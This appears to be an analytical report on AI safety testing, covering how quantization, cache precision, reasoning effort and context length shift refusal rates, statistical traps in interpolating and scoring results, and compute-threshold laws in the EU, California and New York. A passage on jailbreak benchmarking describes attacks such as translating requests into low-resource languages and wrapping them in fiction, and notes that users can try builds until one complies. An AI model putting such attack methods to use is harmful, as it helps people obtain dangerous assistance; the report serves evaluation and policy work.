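OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort and a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for the company's flagship model of September 2026. Nobody can test safety at every combination of reasoning effort and input length, so developers have to choose which ones to test.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish system cards alongside new models to describe their safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested the final version with thinking on, the only mode available to users, and without the extra safeguards that run in production. It ran the tests through the API, the interface for programmers, with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). It also ran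 them with the system prompt from its consumer site, claude.ai, which includes safety instructions. The text on harmful requests gives no temperature, numerical precision or context length.

The system prompt alone changes which model looks safer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
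| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 through the API and better on claude.ai, and both gaps are more than twice the combined margins of error. Most of the API gap comes from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict and often counts such answers as failures.

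For models that let users turn thinking on or off, Anthropic combines the results from both modes, so readers can't tell whether one mode is less safe than the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests run without production safeguards. Its text on harmful requests and jailbreaks does not give the effort level, temperature or precision used. OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI probably means situations more than engineering settings, but the warning applies to both. Developers can also get a setting wrong. Three weeks after release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier test.

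Other documents vary in how much detail they give. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the previous model's card for its approach to safety evaluation. Developers sometimes report more about tests of dangerous abilities, since the set-up affects how much of a model's ability testers can draw out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the details that one developer gave about its biological tests, including the tools, agent software and thinking mode.

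Reasoning effort is probably the most important omission, because users choose it. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol has the same five effort levels, and OpenAI sets the default to medium. Testing only the highest level might not capture the most extreme result. In a correction to its June system card, Anthropic (2026) noted that Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than max. Vending-Bench tests ability, but Fu and colleagues found that effort had large effects on safety too.

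If a developer serves a model at one precision and a fixed temperature, and the tests used the same values, evaluators don't need to infer how safe the model is at other precisions or temperatures. With open models, however, anyone can change both settings.

### What two test points say about the middle

Suppose a tester has measured a model's refusal rate at two settings. If the rate is monotonic between those settings, meaning that it never changes direction, it stays between the two measured rates. This is useful only when the two rates are close. If they are 99% and 8%, the rate at a setting in between could be anywhere from 8% to 99%. Two measurements also can't show that the rate is monotonic, so the tester needs another reason to believe it, such as a well-tested mechanism or a finer series of tests on a very similar model.

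A weaker assumption is that f changes by at most L points per unit of x. Starting from a, it can't fall below f(a) − L(x − a). It also has to get back to f(b), so it can't fall below f(b) − L(b − x). These two limits cross at the lowest value f can reach,

(f(a) + f(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

The highest possible value is the same expression with a plus sign, up to a maximum of 100%.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests with no added text and 78% with 200,000 tokens of added text, and its refusal rate changes by at most 0.4 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. The rate could still drop to 39% somewhere in between, 40 points below the average of the two measured rates. Testing more lengths narrows the range of possible rates, as the table shows for cases where the model refuses about 79% of requests at every tested length.

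| Spacing between tests | Lowest possible refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 39% |
| 100,000 tokens | 59% |
| 50,000 tokens | 69% |
| 25,000 tokens | 74% |

Halving the spacing halves the largest dip the tests could miss. Ruling out a hidden dip of more than m points requires a spacing of at most 2m/L, which here means testing nine lengths for m = 5. Margins of error in the measured rates widen the range further.

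L is hard to justify. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply within the first 500 words of related text and then hardly changed, so a value of L based on the flat stretch would have been far too low. If a tester can't justify assuming either a monotonic trend or a maximum rate of change, the refusal rate between the tested settings could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

### A straight line through the cache results

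The cache experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how far off an inferred result can be. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.0% of 320 harmful requests with a 4-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache. Linear interpolation gives (65.0 + 34.7)/2, or about 49.8%, at 3 bits. The measured rate was 76.6%, 26.7 points higher.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, treat the three rates as independent. The standard error of the gap is then

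√[(0.766 × 0.234 + (0.650 × 0.350 + 0.347 × 0.653)/4) / 320] = 0.030,

or 3.0 points, so the gap is almost nine standard errors wide. The rates aren't really independent, because all three tests used the same prompts. But each prompt contributes a value between −1 and 1 to the gap, so the standard error can't exceed 1/√320, or 5.6 points. Even then, the gap would be nearly five standard errors.

Assuming a monotonic trend would also have failed, because the 3-bit rate of 76.6% is outside the range from 34.7% to 65.0%. A limit on the rate of change would have held only if it was at least 41.9 points per bit, the steepest change between neighbouring precisions. A tester who knew that figure in advance could have concluded only that the 3-bit rate was between 23.1% and 76.6%.

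Llama refused more than predicted, but the same method can overestimate refusals just as badly. Qwen2.5-7B refused 62.8% of the requests with an 8-bit cache and 35.3% with a 3-bit one, so a straight line predicts 40.8% at 4 bits. The measured rate was 18.1%. A tester who hasn't measured the middle doesn't know whether the model will refuse more or less than predicted, so they need to plan for an error of this size in either direction. Llama's extra refusals weren't clearly an improvement either, as it also refused many more harmless prompts.

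Interpolation can also fail without any reversal. On AdvBench, Gemma-2-9B refused 98.8% of requests at 4 bits, 98.3% at 3 bits and 8.1% at 2 bits. A straight line between the 4-bit and 2-bit results underestimates the 3-bit refusal rate by 45 points, because almost all of the drop occurs between 3 and 2 bits.

### Testing for a reversal

Researchers often fit a quadratic curve, f = a + bx + cx², and report a reversal if the curve bends significantly and peaks within the tested range. But a metric that rises and levels off can also pass this test. Suppose five evenly spaced settings give refusal rates of 40, 70, 78, 80 and 81%. The best-fitting quadratic explains 96% of the variation, but it peaks at 83.6% near the fourth setting and falls to 79.1% at the fifth, while the measured rates keep rising. A quadratic is symmetrical about its peak, so fitting the steep rise on the left forces a decline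 on the right.

Uri Simonsohn's two-lines test avoids this problem. The tester splits the range at a breakpoint and fits a straight line to each side. The result counts as a reversal only if the two slopes have opposite signs and both differ significantly from zero. In the example, splitting at the third setting gives slopes of +19 and +1.5 points per step, so this does not count as a reversal. Trying many breakpoints and keeping the most striking result would produce false alarms. One solution is to choose the breakpoint using half of the prompts and run the test on the other half.

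With only three settings, the two lines are the changes between neighbouring settings. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose by 11.6 points from 4 to 3 bits and then fell by 41.9 points. If the rates are treated as independent, each change has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so both are significant. The rise is still significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the study's eleven models.

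A change that isn't significant may still be real, because the test may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test checks whether the change is small enough to ignore. Kaya set the margin at ±5 points and required the whole 90% interval to lie inside it. With a forced start, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B passed on the judge model's labels, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. It failed on the human labels, where the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7 and was consistent with both no change and a large one. A claim that safety falls and then levels off needs an equivalence test for the level part, and passing at two settings doesn't show that safety is level between them.

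### How many prompts a test needs

The number of prompts depends on churn as well as on the size of the change, because labels that switch in both directions add noise. Let ψ be the churn and δ the change in the rate, both as fractions. If both settings use the same prompts, a 90% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level takes about

n = (1.96√ψ + 1.28√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

prompts. A reversal involves two changes. If a tester has a 90% chance of detecting each one, the chance of detecting both is at least 80%. The table gives the number of prompts per setting for a rise and a fall of equal size.

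| Test design | 5-point rise and fall | 10-point rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, 15% churn | 630 | 155 |
| Same prompts, 30% churn | 1,260 | 310 |
| Different prompts at each setting, rates near 50% | 2,100 | 520 |

The 4-bit builds in Kaya's experiment typically had 15% churn, and the 3-bit cache changed 27% of Llama's labels. HarmBench's 320 requests are therefore just enough to detect a 10-point turn in a cache experiment and far too few to detect a 5-point one. Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Running those 160 conversations at several settings would reveal only large turns, especially since conversations from the same scenario are likely to be similar.

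Kaya had this problem with Qwen2.5-3B. Adding the 4-bit rounding error to the original weights should have reproduced the 4-bit build's behaviour. On the first 150 prompts, harmful replies rose by 0.7 points with the added error and 4.7 points in the real build, with an interval of −9.3 to +1.3 for the difference. On all 562 prompts, the rises were 4.8 and 6.2 points, and the apparent failure to reproduce the build's behaviour mostly disappeared.

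### Reversals that come from the metric

The scoring method can determine the direction of a trend even when an evaluation uses enough prompts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B Chat 100 times each, without jailbreaks. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the program they ran. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of its 100 replies passed.

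| Scoring method | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Judge model with a written rubric | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | About 42% |

With a single reply per request, all three automatic methods gave 0%, so all three show that repetition makes the model less safe, but their estimates of how much differ by a factor of two. The keyword check accepted incoherent replies that merely contained words from the request. The judge's 50% may be too low, since it is unclear from the paper whether the judge scored all 100 replies or only one that another model had selected. The judge and the human reader differ by only about four requests.

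Sampling more replies makes at least one scoring mistake more likely. If a check wrongly counts 5% of harmless replies as harmful, the chance that it does so for at least one of 100 independent harmless replies is 99.4%. The invented example below shows how such mistakes can reverse a comparison.

| | Useful help, per reply | Garbled text with no refusal phrase, per reply | Useful help within 100 replies | Passes keyword check within 100 replies |
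|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A | 0.1% | 5% | 9.5% | 99.5% |
| Build B | 0.7% | 1% | 50.5% | 82.0% |

A developer who switched from build A to build B and used the keyword check would report that safety had improved by 17.5 points, when an accurate judge would find that it had worsened by 41 points.

Nguyen and colleagues found similar reversals between real attacks. Translating requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate of eight attacks when scored by keywords (96.0%) and the lowest when scored by the judge (2.7%). They read 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English.

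Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, against 32% for one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. The researchers then gave the story attack five replies instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. The story attack then succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewriting attack on 16%. This changed both the number of replies and the variety of rewritten prompts, so it doesn't isolate either effect. OpenAI avoids part of the problem by reporting jailbreak results for a range of attempt limits, counting the model as passing only if it resists every attempt.

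### Testing everything or testing what ships

Testing every combination of five precisions, six temperatures, six context lengths and five effort levels would mean 900 combinations, or 567,000 replies at 630 prompts each. Long contexts add further computation. Running 630 prompts at GPT-6 Astra's maximum input length, at all five effort levels, would take about 2.9 billion input tokens.

Changing one setting at a time from a common baseline needs only 19 combinations and about 12,000 replies. This works if each setting's effect doesn't depend on the others. The evidence for that is reasonable in some cases. Prasad and Pal found that quantization and temperature rarely compound, and Xu and colleagues found that 512 to 8,192 tokens of filler didn't systematically worsen the damage from cache compression. But context length and reasoning effort clearly interact in Fu and colleagues' results,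 so developers should test those two together.

Testing each shipped build of a compressed model takes even less work and avoids interpolation. Kaya recommends comparing every 4-bit build with its original, alongside an 8-bit control. Running both of the study's main prompt sets on all three versions requires about 2,900 replies, and later builds can reuse the results for the original and the control. For cache compression, Xu and colleagues needed up to about ten GPU-hours per model to test a full series of precisions. Their method for finding the vulnerable layers and choosing a fix takes about 35 GPU-minutes.

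The fix also needs testing. Keeping the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B's cache at 16 bits restored almost all of the model's lost refusals, but keeping the first four at 16 bits restored fewer. An engineer who assumed that protecting more layers is always safer would have used more memory and got a worse result.

Routine performance monitoring cannot replace these checks. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. With a 3-bit cache, refusals on AdvBench fell from 87.5% to zero, while speed barely changed, from 25.3 to 24.2 tokens per second, and the share of accepted drafts rose slightly. The exact refusal figure is doubtful because this model predicts ordinary text so badly at that precision. Whatever the true figure, neither speed nor draft acceptance would have indicated a problem.

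Each result from a targeted check covers only one build, and the developer of an open model cannot control which builds people run.

### When coarse testing is enough

Some models refuse so firmly that moderate changes hardly affect them. The table gives refusal rates on AdvBench's 520 requests at different cache precisions.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
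| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 |

For the first two models, testing only at 16 and 3 bits would have given the right answer for everything in between. Such models probably have few prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying. They also already refuse almost as often as they can, so the only reversal that could matter is a dip in refusals between the tested settings. If one developer serves a strongly aligned model in a few configurations and has a limited testing budget, testing only the mildest and harshest configurations is defensible.

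But a high refusal rate at full precision doesn't identify such a model. Qwen2.5-7B looked just as strong as the other two at 16 and 8 bits, then lost nearly all its refusals at 4 bits. The tests therefore have to include the harshest setting anyone will use.

The prompts also have to be hard enough to reveal a change. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate fell from 66.9% at 16 bits to 61.2% at 3 bits. The model stopped refusing about 31 prompts and started refusing 13 others, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.01). On AdvBench, the measured refusal rate fell by less than one percentage point under the same compression.

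Coarse tests are also poorly suited to rare failures. Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to about 0.5% of harmful requests on claude.ai. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate would require about 4,700 prompts per setting, if each setting used different prompts.

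## Laws and company policies that rely on thresholds

Threshold rules for AI models usually depend on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or a score on a test of dangerous abilities. None of the legal cut-offs below depends on how often a model refuses harmful requests, or on its precision, context length or temperature.

### Thresholds in law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives an approximation for ordinary large language models,

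C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Cut-off | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
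| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, frontier developers | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

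The example model would cross both EU cut-offs but not the Californian one.

The first EU cut-off is only indicative. The second creates a legal presumption that a model above it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider can contest this by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced. But the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a model harmless, so a high refusal rate doesn't exempt it. The Commission can also designate a model below the cut-off as a systemic risk. Providers may estimate their compute with an error of up to 30%, so a model reported at 0.9 × 10^25 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25.

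These rules already apply. Enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, depend on what the provider intends the system for, not on compute. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives December 2027 as their new starting date.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The revenue test has little to do with that danger and mainly indicates which developers can afford to comply. A developer with a 10^26-operation model and $400 million in revenue must publish a report with the model but doesn't need a safety framework. California's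 legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, but the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state also adopted the $500 million revenue test for large developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

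### Scrutiny and permission

A model that crosses any of these legal cut-offs gets extra scrutiny but isn't banned. Other thresholds determine whether an activity may go ahead. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that scores above a limit on a test of weapons knowledge. Thresholds that trigger scrutiny need different evidence from those that can block an activity.

A threshold for scrutiny is useful if the models above it are riskier on average than the rest. Flagging a model by mistake leads to one unnecessary evaluation. Dangerous models below the threshold can still escape scrutiny, so the rule needs a backstop such as the Commission's power to designate individual models.

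A rule that lets a model go ahead whenever a measured quantity is below a threshold uses that threshold in place of an evaluation. The rule is safe only if every model below the threshold has a level of risk that society accepts. If risk never falls as the quantity rises, regulators can verify this by checking the risk at the threshold, because models below it are at most as risky. If risk changes direction, they have to check the whole range below the threshold.

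A permission rule with threshold T works as long as risk is acceptable below T and unacceptable above it, even if the risk curve has small rises and dips. But regulators rarely know the curve, and they may change r*, the highest risk they accept. A single cut-off works for every possible r* only if risk is monotonic.

### When a single cut-off is the best rule

In practice, models with the same training compute differ in risk, so regulators have to work with probabilities. Let π be the share of all models that are dangerous, and let f_D(x) and f_S(x) be the distributions of x among dangerous and safe models. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs k times as much as blocking a safe one. Blocking models at x then reduces the expected cost if

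f_D(x) / f_S(x) > (1 − π) / (kπ).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio. If it never falls as x rises, which statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio condition, the models worth blocking are exactly those above some cut-off, whatever the values of k and π. The condition means that the share of dangerous models never falls as x rises.

The invented example below breaks the condition. It has 500 models in five equal groups, ordered by training compute.

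| Group | Dangerous | Safe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least compute) | 30 | 70 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 5 | 95 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 15 | 85 | 0.71 |
| 5 (most compute) | 40 | 60 | 2.67 |

A fifth of the models are dangerous. If k is 4, the right-hand side is 0.8/(4 × 0.2) = 1, so a regulator should block groups 1 and 5. That blocks 130 safe models and releases 30 dangerous ones, for a total loss of 130 + 4 × 30 = 250. The best single cut-off blocks only group 5, which blocks 60 safe models but releases 60 dangerous ones, half of them from group 1, for a loss of 300. Lowering the cut-off to include group 1 would block every model, for a loss of 400.

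The same cut-off would still be a reasonable way to choose which models to evaluate. Evaluating the 100 models in group 5 would find 40 dangerous ones, compared with about 20 in a random 100, even though the correlation between compute group and danger is only 0.09 across all 500 models. The cut-off would miss the other 60 dangerous models, though, so an evaluator with time for 200 models would do better to evaluate groups 1 and 5 than groups 4 and 5.

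Whether small models pose greater real risks than some larger ones depends on the kind of harm. Small chat models exploited simulated therapy patients more than large ones did, so a rule about therapy chatbots that exempted small models could miss the most harmful ones. For the catastrophic risks in SB 53, high risk from very small models is less plausible, because a very small model probably lacks the ability to help with a weapon, however readily it complies with requests.

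### The dispute over training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the most detailed defence of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute is the best available first filter because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because developers can estimate it before training begins, which they can't do with most measures of risk. It is also easy to calculate, and cloud companies can verify it without learning a developer's secrets. Cutting compute to avoid the rule usually makes the model less capable, which tends to make it less dangerous.

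They think compute should trigger notification and evaluation, though they don't claim that it measures risk well. In their view, the evaluation results should decide which safeguards a model needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone if developers could later remove any that proved unnecessary.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and say it shouldn't determine whether a risky activity is acceptable. They recommend basing that decision mainly on tests of what the model can do.

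The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker is more sceptical. According to Heim and Koessler, her 2024 paper argues that compute is a questionable proxy for risk and that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that regulators use thresholds only as a first step, which they say Hooker overlooks. That answers the objection about risk as long as a real evaluation follows, but the objection about obsolescence is harder to dismiss.

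A fixed compute threshold can go out of date in two ways. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of one year's largest run would be 1/64 of the largest run three years later and would cover many models that are no longer at the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years, and models with that ability would fall below a threshold of 10^25.

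The EU faces this problem now. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the California law's definitions for possible updates every year, starting by January 2027. The factors it must consider are mostly practical, such as whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. They don't include how closely compute tracks risk, although the department must also assess recent evidence.

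Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs, is another weak point. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate those outputs, unless they are public, but not the compute that went into the larger model. A distilled model can therefore gain much of the larger model's ability while staying below the compute threshold. The larger model's safety training may not carry over, as the distilled DeepSeek models' poor scores suggest.

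On balance, the evidence supports using compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to decide which models to allow, because some risks seem to grow with model size and others seem to shrink.

### Thresholds in company policies

Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe an ability that a model shouldn't have without extra safeguards. In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic largely agreed on which abilities matter, including helping with weapons and cyberattacks, and acting without human control. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish capability thresholds of their own choosing, describe how they assess them, and review the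 results when deciding whether to deploy a model.

Capability thresholds avoid some of the problems that reversals cause. If harm is willingness times ability, harm can't exceed ability. A model that succeeds at 2% of dangerous tasks can do harm on at most 2% of such requests, even if poor compression stops it from refusing any of them. Pruning and quantization also tend to reduce ability, so a model that is below the threshold at full precision will usually stay below it after compression.

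But other settings can increase ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. A company should therefore test a model at the settings where it is most capable, or the model could score just below a threshold that it crosses at another setting. The best settings aren't always the highest ones, as Claude Fable 5's business results showed.

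The protection also ends once a model passes the threshold, because permission to release it then depends on safeguards. Suppose a model attempts 2% of the dangerous tasks it is asked to do and succeeds at 60% of those attempts. Its expected harm is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 per request. If a compressed build attempts 20% and succeeds at 55% of those, its expected harm is 0.11, about nine times as high. A capability test would not reveal this increase because the build is slightly less capable, and the company based its decision on a refusal rate that the build no longer has.

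A risk threshold would cover both factors, since it limits the probability and severity of harm directly. Koessler and colleagues point to US aviation rules, under which a failure that prevents safe flight should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They consider such limits better in principle but think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to depend on. A strict limit could also tempt companies to produce low estimates. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

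### Changes made after the evaluation

In the EU, a provider that quantizes its own model remains responsible for the quantized version. The European Commission's guidelines count distillation, quantization and merging by the original provider as stages in the life of the same model. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider has to keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life. The guidelines don't require a separate safety test of each version, but a provider that sold an untested 4-bit version would find it hard to argue that it had assessed the risk continuously.

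If someone other than the original provider modifies the model, they in principle become the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test that is easier to apply, the Commission suggests checking whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, it says that this high threshold will exempt most modifications.

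Ordinary quantization uses far less than a third of the original compute. For the example model with 400 billion parameters, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Quantizing the model using GPTQ with a calibration sample of 262,000 tokens requires running it on the sample, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2.1 × 10^17 in total. Even if choosing the rounded values took ten times as much, the whole job would need less than a five-millionth of the threshold. Pruning without retraining takes similarly little compute.

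Retraining a compressed model could in theory take more than a third of the original training compute, but few people would use that much to compress a model. If the model keeps all its parameters, the formula C ≈ 6PD means that someone would have to retrain it on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original number. If pruning removes half the weights and the hardware skips them, the number rises to 10 trillion, because each token takes half as many operations. Training at low precision doesn't change these numbers, because the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

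The compute test therefore does not detect changes in behaviour caused by quantization. Some small Llama builds lost more than half of their refusals this way. Those models are far too small to pose a systemic risk, but a similar loss in a much larger model might well count as a significant change in risk under the general principle. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could look at the change in behaviour instead, although the guidelines give no example of this.

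The Commission chose a high threshold because a provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's risks. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Anyone who releases an open model today can expect others to make 4-bit builds within days, and could test a few common ones before release.

California has a similar gap. SB 53 includes compute used for later modifications in the total, but only when the developer makes them itself. Someone who quantizes another company's model uses too little compute to count as a frontier developer. The company that made the model must publish a new report before it deploys a "substantially modified" version, and its safety framework must explain how it decides what counts as substantial. The company's own criteria therefore determine whether switching to 4-bit weights or a tenfold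 longer context requires a report. Listing such changes explicitly would improve a framework.

According to Mayer Brown, systems already in use when the EU's rules for high-risk systems start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. If a hospital or employer moved an older system to a compressed model, whether the rules apply could depend on whether that counts as a significant design change.

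### The comparison with chemicals

Toxicologists have long dealt with a similar problem. To set a limit for a chemical, they typically give animals several doses, find the highest dose that does no visible harm, and divide it by a safety factor, often 100. This assumes that smaller doses do no more harm than larger ones. Some studies of chemicals that act like hormones have reported effects at low doses that weaken or disappear at higher ones. Regulators have generally kept the usual assumption and examined apparent exceptions case by case, checking whether other studies repeat the result and whether there is a plausible biological mechanism.

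It would also make sense to ask for replication and a mechanism in AI safety, where many reported turning points rest on one experiment. But the comparison with toxicology is limited, because a milligram of a chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, while two 4-bit builds of a model can shift its behaviour in opposite directions. There may be no general curve for precision that regulators could establish once and then rely on. However, a developer can cheaply run thousands of tests on the exact build that people will use, which a toxicologist cannot do with a person.

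Someone who wants help with a crime can try different builds of an open model until one complies, so for open models the worst available setting matters more than the average one. Pollutants are different because people don't usually choose the dose that harms others most.

### Better rules

One remedy is to set limits on measured behaviour. Suppose a rule allows a build if fewer than 5% of its replies to 400 harmful requests are harmful. A build with a true rate of 6% would pass about 17% of the time by chance. If a company tested ten such builds and the results were independent, at least one would pass about 85% of the time. Since quantization methods and calibration samples are easy to vary, a company could find a passing build without making anything safer.

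A stricter rule would require 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, which allows at most 12 harmful replies out of 400. A build with a true rate of 6% would then pass less than 1% of the time. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty, and this rule is one way to add such a margin.

The safety margin has to apply to the outcome, such as the rate of harmful replies, because a margin on a setting such as context length can fail if the trend reverses. For example, a company that found a model safe at 200,000 tokens might allow only 100,000 to be cautious, although the model could be less safe at 100,000. A low measured rate of harmful replies is a good sign at any setting, provided that the judge scoring the replies is accurate. The rule should also limit refusals of harmless requests, or companies could comply by making a model refuse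 almost everything.

A second option is to use a range instead of a single threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe how the UK's nuclear regulator sets two limits for the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public. Above one in 10,000 the risk is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. An AI rule could similarly have a middle band in which a model needs closer examination, so that a tiny difference in score doesn't move a model straight from acceptable to unacceptable.

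A rule could also approve a model for a range of settings, such as 8 to 16 bits and up to 100,000 tokens. Anyone who went outside those settings would know that the approval no longer applied. But the approval would be only as reliable as the tests done within that range. Extending legal duties to a lower arm, like group 1 in the example, would burden many small developers, which California's legislators specifically wanted to avoid. Legislators would need good evidence that the lower arm exists, and there is little so far for catastrophic risks.

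Re-testing after a change is the remedy the experiments support best. Bit counts and general quality were poor guides to which builds became less safe, so a change such as a new build, a new cache format or a longer maximum context should itself trigger re-testing. The comparison with an 8-bit control described earlier would cost little for any company that serves a model to the public.

Frequent re-testing produces false alarms. If a company checks 20 builds that haven't changed in safety, each at the 5% significance level, it should expect about one significant result by chance. Confirming each result on new prompts before acting on it would remove most of these false alarms.

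For open models, it is hard to decide who should test compressed builds, because the people who make most of them have no legal duties and may have no budget. The original developer could release its own compressed builds with test results. Users would then have less reason to download an untested copy, and in the EU the developer's existing legal duties would cover those builds.

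## Forecasts of risk from trend lines

Developers and regulators want to know how a model will behave with a thousand times as many users or at ten times the size, and whether the next release will be safer. They often answer by extending a trend line, which works fairly well when only the number of queries grows but much less well when the model itself changes.

### From a few queries to many

An evaluation with 1,000 prompts can easily miss a failure that only one query in 100,000 would trigger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of such failures before any occur. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that almost always gets a refusal might still have an elicitation probability of 0.01%. A tester can estimate this probability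 by sampling many replies, or by computing the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows a power law,

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q(n) rises towards 1. The table applies the formula to two invented models. A tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the rest.

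| Queries | Riskiest query, model A | Riskiest query, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 1,900 |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological, and generated 100,000 queries about how to make each one. They fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 queries and predicted how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

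The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average and the previous figure cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses probably don't matter, because the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Overestimating risk is the safer error, because an underestimate can falsely reassure people.

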